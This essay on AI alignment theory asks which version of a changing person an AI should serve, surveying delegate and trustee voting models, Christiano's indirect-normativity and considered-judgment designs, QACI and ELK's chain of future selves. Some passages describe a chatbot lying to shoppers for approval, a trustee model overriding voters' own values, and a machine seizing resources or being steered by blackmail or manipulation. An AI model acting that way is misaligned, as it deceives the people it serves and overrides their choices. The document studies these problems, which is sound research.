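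Dolores accepted that the racist would have the veto. She asked whether the commenter would prefer programmers to write their own morality into the machine, so that it ignored the parts of people's personalities the programmers disliked. As a possible limit, she suggested having the models behave as if they knew every fact the machine knew. This would prevent racism based on simple factual error, though she thought it might be tricky to build. It would also mean using the judgments of a better-informed person who doesn't exist yet instead of those of the present self.

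Dolores also said that she couldn't formalise "valid continuation" for today's society, let alone for all future ones, so the people concerned should make the choice. The commenter answered that the idea was hard to formalise because it was confused. In the commenter's view, the machine would be asking a simulated person a question made of "almost-meaningless words", and might as well use a made-up word and ask whether the successor is a "wakalix".

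Leaving the choice to people avoids imposing values on them, but it doesn't give the question a meaning. Ada can only choose if she understands what she is choosing. The machine could ask something clearer, such as "Would you want to prevent yourself from becoming this person?" Ada could answer that, but she would rely on her present values, and so would the racist. Dolores had said that the check involved no value judgments, but answering the question seems to require them once people understand it.

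The veto is also hard to reconcile with the heroin rule. Someone who wants heroin today can't have it, because their later reports count for more than their present choice. Yet the same person could reject a future self who had come to despise drugs, because their present judgment of a future self is final.

Another commenter gave a reason not to trust present judgments too much. The commenter wrote that people have something like a treasure map for finding morality but haven't reached the treasure. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine, it would still have their preconceptions. The present selves in the poll would be in the same position.

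### Changing one's mind and answering at random

If Ada gives a different answer on Friday because she has thought again, a simulation of her should probably change its answer too. But if her answer changed only because she was tired, the change is noise and the simulation shouldn't reproduce it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) investigated how often people's moral answers change and whether the reason can be identified from the answers alone.

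Researchers showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of children who depended on them, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

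On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They did so less often when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other than when the features were evenly split. People who took more features into account changed their answers more often. Because the changes depended on how hard the choice was and how the person made it, they weren't purely random.

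The researchers then looked for changes in how each person decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to a person's answers from each session and had the models from different sessions judge 10,000 new pairs. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they calculated

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If Ada's models from Monday and Friday agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would give 50 per cent, her model stability is 0.6. This measure can distinguish between two people who change their answers equally often. One may be applying the same weights but giving inconsistent answers on close calls, while the other has started to care about different things.

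| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady model | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Steady answers, changing model | 49 | They also relied on fewer features, from a more complicated start |
| Changing answers, steady model | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
| Changing answers, changing model | 153 | They kept using many features but changed the weights substantially |

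The researchers don't think the choices justify calling the third row noise and the fourth moral change. People in the fourth group answered faster than those in the third, so they may have been less careful. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

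Instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, although it did worse than the individual networks in every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the last group also got worse as time passed since training. These changes occurred within two weeks, among people who had no patient in front of them. Researchers use test-retest accuracy as the ceiling for a twin, but it doesn't distinguish between answers that changed because the person had reconsidered and answers that changed because they had lost concentration.

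### Judging after the consequences

One way to get a better judgment from someone is to wait until they know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues did this with simulated outcomes when they trained the shopping chatbots described earlier. They distinguish two ways to value a piece of advice. Let $U(s)$ be what the purchase is worth to the shopper if the facts are $s$. The foresight value uses the shopper's beliefs $b$ after talking to the chatbot, and the hindsight value uses a separate model's prediction $P$ of the facts:

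$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely claims that a set has 8K resolution, and the shopper becomes 90 per cent sure that it does. The foresight value of buying is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Now suppose that the simulated outcome is correct four times in five. The hindsight value is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the chatbot would do better to admit that the set is unsuitable and let the shopper leave without buying. The simulator is sometimes wrong, but the chatbot can't increase its error rate by lying, because the simulator's input doesn't include what the chatbot said.

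Real shoppers made much better purchases with the chatbot trained on hindsight than with the one trained on immediate approval. Their purchases averaged 0.43 with the first and −0.16 with the second, on a scale where −1 is an unsuitable purchase and 1 is the cheapest suitable one. Shoppers' immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also tended to be higher when the purchase was better, while ratings of the other chatbot had no significant relation to the quality of the purchase. So a person's first reaction can be a reasonable target for a simulation when nobody has misled them.

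Hindsight was a clear improvement because the researchers had given each shopper a requirement that stayed the same throughout. The shopper who wanted 8K resolution before the purchase still wanted it afterwards and had only learned whether the set had it. Heroin changes what the person wants, as well as what they know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same distinction. A machine can handle some changes by assuming that people are learning what they wanted all along, but that assumption doesn't help when their values have changed. Hindsight also wouldn't help with Bob the believer, who would give his conspiracy theories an excellent rating.

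### Delegates and trustees

A machine could also try to work out what is good for Ada over many years and act on that. Political theorists have long argued about this choice for elected representatives. A delegate votes as the voters would, and a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is best. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

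Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. They used biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. With a weight $w$ on the long term, each option's total is

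$$U = (1-w)\,u_{\text{short}} + w\,u_{\text{long}},$$

and the trustee votes for the option with the higher total. In another version, the model scored six successive five-year periods.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. The delegate predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. The trustee scored "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. "Yes" therefore wins when

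$$55 + 15w > 75 - 25w,$$

which means when $w$ is above 0.5. The trustee's vote turns entirely on how much Maria's future counts, and the programmer sets that number.

The delegate predicted that Margaret, another Republican, would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. The trustee scored "yes" at 85 and 90 and "no" at 50 and 40, so it votes for the pension whatever the weight. In her case, the disagreement with the trustee has nothing to do with patience. The trustee counted the money and the security, but its explanation doesn't mention her belief in self-reliance.

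Across the contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards the model's default, which is the position it took when given no description of a voter. The table shows how often votes agreed with that default.

| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, all voters | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, all voters | 63% | 83% |
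| Republicans, average of four models | 19% | 62% |
| Independents, average of four models | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats, average of four models | 92% | 86% |

Voters with incomes below $50,000 also moved a lot, from 54 to 76 per cent, while those above $100,000 moved from 73 to 78. The defaults tended to be liberal, so the trustee changed the votes of people who disagreed with the model and mostly kept the other votes the same.

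The trustee did better on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Support for restricting emissions rose from about 75 per cent to nearly 100. But the models' own defaults generally matched the experts on these questions, so the same drift towards the default could explain both the better answers here and the apparent bias on questions where people reasonably disagree. We also can't check whether either role served the voters well, because the voters were invented. The models are old by now, but anyone using a newer one would still have to choose $w$ and decide whether self-reliance counts as a benefit.

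### Choosing the target

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a machine should serve, and found a flaw in each. Six of the rules resemble the targets discussed here.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The machine may turn them into someone easier to please |
| Those they end up with | The machine can ignore every earlier objection |
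| Those they start with | They may be unable to outgrow them |
| Those they would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help them do better than that |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice |
| All those they might come to have, with the machine acting only if none would object | The machine may never be able to act |

Acting on a person's starting preferences doesn't even guarantee that the person stays as they are. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A machine that serves his ambition will push him to become a poet, then keep him at it when he wants to stop.

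The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It allows a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the heroin case, the intervention is worse than doing nothing under the person's present preferences, so the machine cannot intervene. For the same reason, the machine could never hold Ada to her Sunday plan on a Monday morning.

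The numbers in these examples don't determine which rule to use. If we replaced Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he dreads at first and comes to love, the scores could be the same, −100 for the first lesson and 100 for each one after it. But many people would now want the machine to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story in their own examples, without changing the mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable. The difference is whether we think Bob has changed for the better, which is a value judgment.

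Facts can still narrow the choice. There is good reason to discount what Ada said if a chatbot lied to her, a drug is producing her answers, or she was too tired to read the question. But none of these reasons applies at six on Monday, when she is sober, correctly informed and comfortable in bed. No one can score her twin's accuracy until someone decides whether it should match her judgment at that moment or her judgment when she set the alarm, and recording more of her mornings won't settle that question.

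## Can a simulation do the reflecting that the person has not done?

Suppose Ada decides that the machine should follow the judgment she would reach after years of thought about her health, her job and her father's house. She hasn't done that thinking, but perhaps a simulation of her could. Paul Christiano, who argued that perfect imitation can't improve on the person, also worked out two ways for a machine to act on simulated reflection. In a later design, he left most of the reflecting to real people.

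All three designs are forms of indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, such as by pointing to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. For example, *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an ideal process of reflection. A machine can't use this definition until someone specifies the process.

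### A number from a hypothetical Ada

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, specified the process mathematically. Applied to Ada, it works roughly like this:

1. Researchers record in fine detail what goes into Ada and what comes out, for example with brain scans.
2. They define a model, $H$, as the simplest program that fits the recordings.
3. They define a hypothetical setting, $T$, in which $H$ sits at a computer with unlimited power. She can run any program, make copies of herself and simulate other people to work with.
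4. When she has thought for as long as she likes, she outputs a number.
5. The real machine acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

A machine in our world could affect a number produced in an imaginary world. With unlimited computing power, the hypothetical Ada could simulate the Earth, watch what the machine does there, and output a high number only if she approves. If the machine can work this out, it has an incentive to do what she would approve of.

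Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Mathematicians can still use the prime number theorem to estimate that roughly one in every $2^{100} \times \ln 2 \approx 9 \times 10^{29}$ numbers below the limit is prime. Similarly, a machine might conclude that the hypothetical Ada would object to torture, without knowing anything else about her thousand years at the computer. One critic dismissed the plan as handing the problem to an army of simulated people on hardware that doesn't exist. Another reader answered that a machine with weak hardware could adopt the goal immediately, since it only has to reason about what the process would probably output.

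Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution, but he did think it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. Its attraction was that people who feared a catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to the hypothetical Ada, who would have more time. She could also work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. A commenter in *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* liked that the proposal itself makes few assumptions about those questions.

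### The simplest model may not be Ada

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already pointed out a problem with step 2, which is that the shortest program that fits someone's behaviour may describe the whole universe. Suppose the laws of physics and the universe's starting state take 10,000 bits to write down, an address that picks out Ada takes another 1,000, and a separate description of her brain takes $10^{15}$. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are anything like them, the shortest program simulates the whole universe and reads off what happens at Ada's address. This program fits the recordings perfectly, but it contains no separate Ada for step 3 to move to the computer.

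The program might also include a far more powerful agent that is simulating Ada's world. That agent could change her surroundings and control the results without her noticing. It could leave the recordings as they are and interfere only with the number. Different measures of simplicity might deal with some of these problems, but Christiano saw no ready solution to all of them.

Critics also worried that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of Ada might have quite different values. Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model would soon make wrong predictions and researchers could reject it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 22* answered that brains are robust to the changes they normally undergo, but a digital brain could undergo different kinds of change. Christiano's reply seems right for errors that show up in the recordings.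 But Ada has never sat at a computer with unlimited power, so a model could match every recording and still be wrong about what she would do there. Christiano later came to think that the definition didn't need to start from such recordings.

### What the setting would do to her

Even a perfect model of Ada might give a bad answer, because Ada herself might give one in the same circumstances. One commenter asked readers to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box, and told to spend the rest of their lives on an obvious moral question such as "Should we cure Brad of cancer?" They might become resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of them would do the same.

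Christiano replied that the box would be nothing like a prison. Ada would probably first make herself an extremely pleasant place to work, and then create a community from copies of herself or simulations of others. But she might create an attractive companion for the evenings, then find more and more ways to enjoy herself, and never return to the question. She could also wirehead herself, with no one to stop her. If she builds a community, she has to organise it and keep everyone's values from drifting, including her own, before she has learned how to do either. Her early choices would affect her later ones, so two attempts that began with slightly different decisions could end with very different numbers.

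Christiano raised the possibility that Ada would realise her situation was hypothetical. A computer that never runs out of power would be strong evidence of this. He expected that in her place he would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Ada might decide that people like her matter as much as anyone on Earth, or that nobody in her world matters, including the people she had created. The real Ada might never have considered either view, and it's unclear why her machine should act on one that the hypothetical Ada reached because of her unusual situation.

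Readers of the 2012 design found further problems, some with better replies than others.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ada accidentally starts a program that never ends, so she never outputs a number. | The computer could stop any program after, say, a million years of running. But she may eventually need programs without a limit. |
| Real people will change, while the model stays as Ada was when researchers recorded her. | The model only begins the process. It can go on to simulate the sorts of minds that people become. |
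| The machine might influence the hypothetical Ada so that she sets it an easy goal. | She can refuse all contact with it, and avoid simulating it, until she knows how to do so safely. |
| To judge the machine's actions, she may have to simulate worlds full of suffering, which a moral person would refuse to do. | None of the replies dealt with this directly. |
| If she turns out to be partly selfish, she may tell the machine to serve her and not the real Ada. | Other indirect ways of specifying values have the same difficulty. |

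The post *An argument against indirect normativity* reports another objection, which Christiano agreed was serious, but deliberately leaves out the details. Commenters discussed blackmail, in which a distant agent steers the machine with threats. One commenter said such blackmail endangers many kinds of AI, whatever the source of their goals. Another thought the simulated researchers would notice the danger as readily as anyone else and could refuse to bargain until they understood it.

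### What the machine can infer from the definition

The plan also assumes that if we can tell what the hypothetical Ada would dislike, a machine as clever as us can tell too. A critic tested this assumption by changing the definition to use a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. In the critic's version, researchers give the machine only the hash of Ada's brain data, and the definition begins with an instruction to try every possible file until one matches. With a long enough hash, only the right file will match, and the definition then continues as before.

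The two definitions describe the same number. We can still say that torture would probably lower it, because we know that the hidden file describes a human being. A machine that can't break the hash and has only the definition can't conclude this. So a machine as clever as us may still be unable to repeat our reasoning. The original definition does contain the brain data in readable form, but the critic doubted that an early machine would have enough computing power to turn that data into a usable model of a person.

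Christiano replied that the machine wouldn't have to. It could notice that people are good at predicting other people, and copy their methods or ask them. The critic objected that copying the methods already requires a usable model of a human. Asking would require people to answer questions about torture for a machine that has no concept of it, and nobody knows how to define torture formally.

The machine might also decide to gather resources first and work out its goal later, and do terrible damage before it learned that anyone objected. A more optimistic commenter argued that if the machine could work out that taking over the world would serve its goal, it could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. But it would need to know quite a lot about the hypothetical Ada early on, and the hash argument casts doubt on that.

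### Considered judgment

In a later design, Christiano kept the person in an ordinary room and gave them a few days instead of unlimited time. Ada receives a question, $Q$, as a file on her computer. She can think, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also consult an oracle, $J$, which immediately answers any question she types. At the end, she writes her answer, $R[Q, J]$, in another file. The function $R[J]$ maps every possible question to the answer she would give with that oracle.

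Ada with the oracle should do at least as well as the oracle alone, so $R[J]$ is an improved version of $J$. If she has an oracle that she can't improve on, then

$$J = R[J],$$

and $J$ is her considered judgment. Each answer from the oracle is what she would have written after spending the same few days on that question, with the same oracle to help her. Mathematicians call such a $J$ a fixed point, because applying $R$ leaves it where it was.

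It isn't obvious that a fixed point exists. Suppose Ada always writes the opposite of the oracle's reply on one yes-or-no question. Then neither "yes" nor "no" can be her considered judgment. But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability $p$, she writes "yes" with probability $1 - p$, and the two probabilities match when $p = 1/2$.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to all questions at once. Christiano limits files to a gigabyte, so there are finitely many questions and answers, and an oracle is a finite list of probabilities. Any weighted average of two oracles is also an oracle. Ada can ask only a limited number of questions in a few days, so a slight change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probabilities of her answers only slightly. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees at least one oracle that $R$ leaves unchanged, but not necessarily only one. If Ada copies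 the oracle's reply instead of reversing it, every value of $p$ is a fixed point.

### Perfect chess from a poor player

Suppose Ada knows the rules of chess but plays badly, and she has to decide whether White, who is about to move, can force a win from a given position. She lists White's legal moves and asks the oracle whether White can force a win after each one. If the answer is yes for any of them, she writes "yes". When it is Black's turn, she writes "yes" only if White can force a win after every legal Black move.

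| Position | What Ada finds | Can White force a win? |
|---|---|---|
| White has made move A | One of Black's two replies leads to stalemate | No |
| White has made move B | After either reply, White can give checkmate | Yes |
| Start, with a choice between A and B | The oracle says no to A and yes to B | Yes, with B |

She can recognise checkmate without help. If the oracle is right about every position at most $n$ moves from the end of the game, her method gives the right answer for positions $n + 1$ moves from the end. The oracle's answers are the same as hers, so they are right for 0 moves, therefore for 1, therefore for 2, and so on.

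This argument fails for games in which positions can repeat. If the only legal move from each of two positions leads to the other, Ada answers for each by copying the oracle's answer for the other. "White wins" is then consistent for both positions, and so is "White doesn't win". She can avoid this circularity by asking whether White can win within 50 moves, then within 49, and so on, so that the series of questions ends.

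A perfect twin of Ada would play chess as badly as she does, but her considered judgment would lead to perfect play, even though she could do every step herself. This is how the design might escape the limit on imitation. She could use the same method to carry out a very long computation one step at a time, or to search every possible plan for one that she can't improve on. She could also ask the oracle how to approach a question.

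The decision about her father's house is harder to break into parts. She could ask whether her brother would find somewhere else to live, what the repairs would cost, and whether grief is affecting her judgment. She can't answer some of these questions just by thinking, and her considered judgment might be to send a surveyor. Others depend on how much her brother's home matters to her, and nothing settles that the way checkmate settles a chess game.

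### Predicting the answers and checking a sample

Nobody has the oracle, so Christiano replaced it with a predictor, a program that reads a sequence of data and predicts what comes next. Researchers keep a log of questions, each followed by the answer Ada wrote. When they have a new question, they add it to the end of the log, and the program predicts the next entry. If the log always continues with Ada's answer, a perfect predictor will give that answer. Ada also uses the predictor in place of the oracle while she works, so its answers match the ones she writes with its help, as the definition of her considered judgment requires.

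The log has to contain real answers for this to work. So each time anyone consults the oracle, there is a 1 per cent chance that Ada spends a few days on the question herself and the log records her answer. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the program only predicts what she would have written. The choice has to be random and unpredictable to the program. Otherwise, the program might learn to be accurate only when Ada was going to answer the question herself.

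A 1 per cent sample could still be a lot of work. A machine that asks 300 questions a day would give Ada three new tasks every day, each lasting several days. Her own questions to the oracle can also set off further tasks. If the sampling rate is $r$ and she asks $k$ questions during each task, the expected number of tasks for each question from the machine is

$$r + r(rk) + r(rk)^2 + \dots = \frac{r}{1 - rk}.$$

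With $r = 0.01$ and a chess position that has 30 legal moves, this is about 0.014. If she asks 100 questions per task, each task leads to one more on average, and the expected total is infinite. Christiano mentions that similar tricks could reduce the workload further, and a lower sampling rate would be the obvious first step.

### Checking the right questions

His first version drew the sample from all possible files. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so a program could be right on 99.999 per cent of the files and wrong on every question that makes sense. Also, if Ada tossed a coin 100,000 times and the results spelled out a sensible question about scientific method, she would reasonably suspect something strange was going on and might not answer as she normally would.

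Christiano therefore had the program generate the questions for the sample. The log now contains two types of entry, marked 0 and 1. After a 0, the program receives a question and has to predict Ada's answer. After a 1, it has to predict a question that Ada might ask the oracle while she works. For each check, the program generates a question as it would after a 1, and Ada answers it. If its predictions are good, these questions follow the same distribution as the ones the oracle receives.

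This fixes the gibberish, but questions that are rare in use will be equally rare in the sample. Suppose ten of the machine's 100,000 questions in a year are as important as the sale of the house, and the program is wrong about all ten. If each has a 1 per cent chance of producing a check on a question of that kind, the chance that Ada sees no such question is $0.99^{10}$, about 90 per cent. Consulting her more often on high-stakes questions would help, provided the machine can identify them.

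Christiano assumed a very powerful predictor throughout. He hoped weaker ones could produce reasonable behaviour too, but said this would require many new ideas.

### A child's considered judgment

A four-year-old with a perfect oracle of their own considered judgment would still play terrible chess and have poor views on political economy, probably no better than their first reaction. Ada might do little better if she had only a few seconds for each question. If the definition fails for a child, a wiser being might look at Ada's considered judgment and conclude that the process was fine but she wasn't clever enough to use it.

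Christiano replies that adults may have crossed a threshold. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. Chess clearly has such a threshold, since a child would fail and an adult who applied the method carefully would play perfectly. He also argued that even if no threshold exists in general, our considered judgment is probably much wiser than we are now. That seems plausible for Ada's finances. For the house, we can't independently tell whether she is above the threshold, because nobody knows the right answer to compare with hers.

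### Answers that reproduce themselves

A fixed point can also be bad. A piece of text, $V$, might be so persuasive or confusing that anyone who reads it while working on a question writes $V$ as their own answer. Christiano compared $V$ to a virus. If the oracle replies to everything with $V$, Ada writes $V$ every time, so $J = R[J]$ holds.

He thought such an extreme case unlikely, because Ada can answer some questions without the oracle and wouldn't write $V$ for those. Less extreme versions worried him more. When she searches through every possible argument, she may find one that is very convincing but wrong, and her mistake can then spread to every question that depends on it. He replied that she can also check her reasoning at enormous length, and that what matters is whether her checks remove more mistakes than they introduce.

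A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the oracle gets a share $e$ of yes-or-no questions wrong at random. Ada asks each question in three different wordings and goes with the majority, so her own error rate is

$$3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

If $e$ is 10 per cent, Ada's error rate is 2.8 per cent, and an oracle trained on those answers would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. But if $e$ is 60 per cent, her error rate is 65 per cent, and it rises to 72 per cent in the next round. Error rates of 0 and 100 per cent are both fixed points. The model also assumes that the three mistakes are independent. A persuasive falsehood would probably survive all three wordings, so real checks would have to be more varied. If no amount of checking were enough, Christiano would restrict Ada to questions that lead step by step to ones she can answer directly, as in the chess example with a limit on moves.

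### Variants that ask for less

Christiano also proposed machines with no long-term goal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, quotes Christiano's description of an assistant, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. The machine therefore only has to predict some careful thought about the next step. But when Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good moves.

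Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), keeps the hypothetical reflection but starts it from a real event. Someone receives a file containing a question, works on it for a while, and saves a file containing an answer. The machine's goal then depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. If Ada were the person in the room, she would have her normal desk and a normal afternoon, without the strange comforts of the 2012 setting. Reflecting for longer than an afternoon would take a chain of such intervals, each beginning with the notes from the last.

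The mathematics has to pick out the two files from everything else in the universe. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a function splits a possible world into the piece of data and the rest, so that another piece of data can take its place. The function will return garbage in most worlds, but the hope is that it works often enough for the real answer to stand out. For example, if it works in 1,000 worlds out of a million and returns random files in the rest, Ada's answer appears 1,000 times and each random file about once. But if it returns the same blank file in 5,000 of the failures, the blank file appears more often than Ada's answer and stands out instead. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* gives this difficulty its own heading, the "blob location problem".

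### Returning the reflection to real people

Christiano changed his construction in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center that he wrote with Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. He gave two reasons. A machine might be able to gain power without being able to reason about the abstract definition from 2012, as the hash argument suggested. The definition also relied on people in circumstances unlike any real person's, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. He wanted the people in the new version to be as similar as possible to real people, so that none of them would realise they were hypothetical.

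The report is mainly about how to get a machine to tell people what it knows, for example that a camera shows a diamond in a vault only because a thief has tampered with the camera. An appendix assumes that researchers have solved this problem and describes how they could then give a machine its goals:

1. The machine considers many possible futures, each containing a slightly different Ada tomorrow.
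2. Today's Ada asks factual questions about these people, such as whether each has eaten and is safe, and picks the one whose judgment she would most trust.
3. The machine predicts whom that Ada would pick from the day after.
4. The chain continues for a long time, and the machine takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

Ada only has to recognise a good day, not judge the distant future. She can leave harder questions to later versions of herself who have had time to learn, or to someone else, for instance if she is about to die.

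The machine only has to predict that those later people will want to be alive, well and able to act on their conclusions, not what those conclusions will be. So it keeps them safe and gathers resources for them to use, while they do the reflecting themselves over years of ordinary life. A commenter in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* was more emphatic, writing that every proposal they had seen for AI to replace normal moral deliberation seemed "really bad".

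Small mistakes could add up. If each day's choice had a 0.1 per cent chance of sending Ada permanently off course, the chance of it happening within a year would be $1 - 0.999^{365}$, or about 31 per cent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* replies that people already face this risk, since what Ada does today affects who she will be tomorrow even without a machine. The calculation is also pessimistic, because people can recover from many mistakes.

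Deliberate manipulation is more worrying. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advert. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing looks wrong at any point, so no daily check would catch it. But the person could have seen many other adverts that day, and wouldn't have cared which. If the machine compares the futures that follow from each advert, it will find that the person thinks the paperclips are a bad idea in almost every one. It can then discount the exception without knowing how the advert worked.

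It might be easier for the machine to make Ada content than to give her what she wants. The report's answer is to have people in one possible future judge another, so that the machine gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a future easy to please. But people may recognise their own future among the candidates and favour it, since otherwise they would never exist. Christiano admitted he didn't know how to deal with this weakness.

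Comparing many futures can also give the wrong result without any manipulation. Suppose that slight changes in the air would drive people slowly mad, and the machine considers a thousand atmospheres. Ada ends up mad in nearly all of them, so the sane Ada, who breathes normal air, is in the minority. The report therefore allows exceptions to the majority rule and gives more weight to conditions like those that humans are adapted to. This works for air, where we know what is normal, but it is harder to say which schools, friends and arguments are the normal conditions for thinking about a father's house.

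## Is there one answer that a person would endorse on reflection?

Each of Christiano's procedures ends with the answer of someone who has thought for a long time. But if Ada went through the same years of reflection twice, she might reach different conclusions, and her machine would have no obvious way to choose between them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is one definite judgment a person would reach if fully informed, mostly in debates about what makes a life go well.

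### The ideal adviser

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is whatever you would want yourself to want if you looked at your actual situation with full, vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call this better-informed self an ideal adviser. If Ada is deciding whether to keep her father's house, her ideal adviser is an Ada who knows what the repairs will cost, how her brother would manage elsewhere, and how each possible future would feel. Keeping the house is good for the real Ada if this adviser would want her to want it. The adviser doesn't need a surveyor's report herself, since she already knows what is in it, but she would probably want the real Ada to order one.

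Richard Brandt's 1979 version is based directly on the informed person's desires. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate posted on LessWrong, describes it as measuring how well off people are by how far they satisfy the desires they would have if fully informed.

These theories attract people who think that values depend on the valuer. If the theories are right, keeping the house is good for Ada only because of what she wants or would want, yet she can still be mistaken about whether it is good for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they're incompatible. She can get what she wants and be no better off. Conversely, someone might have no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it.

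According to these theories, something is good for the real Ada because the informed Ada wants it for her. This matters for most of the objections, because it means there is no separate fact about what is good for the real Ada that the informed Ada could get wrong.

### Comparing lives from one viewpoint

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had earlier called the whole approach unworkable. Applied to Ada, the argument runs roughly like this:

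1. To compare the lives open to her, the informed Ada has to know what each would be like to live.
2. Some experiences reveal things that nobody can learn from a description, so she has to live those lives herself.
3. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones.
4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she makes a series of separate judgments, which may conflict.
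5. So there may be no single viewpoint from which she can compare them all.

Sobel illustrates the problem in step 3 with first kisses. A person who has already had many can't find out what it would be like to have a first kiss with someone else. Simulation doesn't remove the difficulty. A machine could run one copy of Ada who stays at her school and another who leaves to live alone on an island. After thirty years, each copy would know only her own life from the inside, and each might rate her own life 9 and the other's 4.

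Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper, a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity each develop some capacities and stifle others, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between ice cream flavours, which don't change your tastes. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer either.

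Rosati also argued that Ada might not care what such an adviser wanted. Suppose someone with little empathy keeps pointing out their friends' faults. Their adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand the situation fully, and so wants the person to stop. But the real person may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to order chocolate pie.

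Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that her arguments don't affect theories that require less, such as what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* disputes the assumption that the adviser must never err. People make rough comparisons between very different lives all the time, and a powerful enough machine might do it better. A commenter there added that a good theory can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some people unclassified.

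Leaving some lives unranked seems reasonable. Allowing the adviser to make errors is harder to fit with the theory, because if a life is good for the real Ada because the informed Ada prefers it, it is unclear what the informed Ada could be wrong about. The debate is still open. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers five objections, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct a person's informed preferences, and concludes that economists and philosophers can rely on particular versions of the theory.

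### The same facts, presented differently

*Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) raises a problem that would remain even if one person could hold all the facts in mind. Someone has to present the facts in some form, and different forms can produce different desires. Ada could learn about the same repairs from a bill for £60,000, a figure of £5,000 a year for twelve years, or a photograph of damp spreading across her father's bedroom wall. She might sell the house after reading the total, keep it after reading the yearly figure, and cry after seeing the photograph.

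Even if we told the adviser to use every presentation, she would have to go through them in some order and give each some amount of attention, and "full information" doesn't specify either.

### Why idealise at all?
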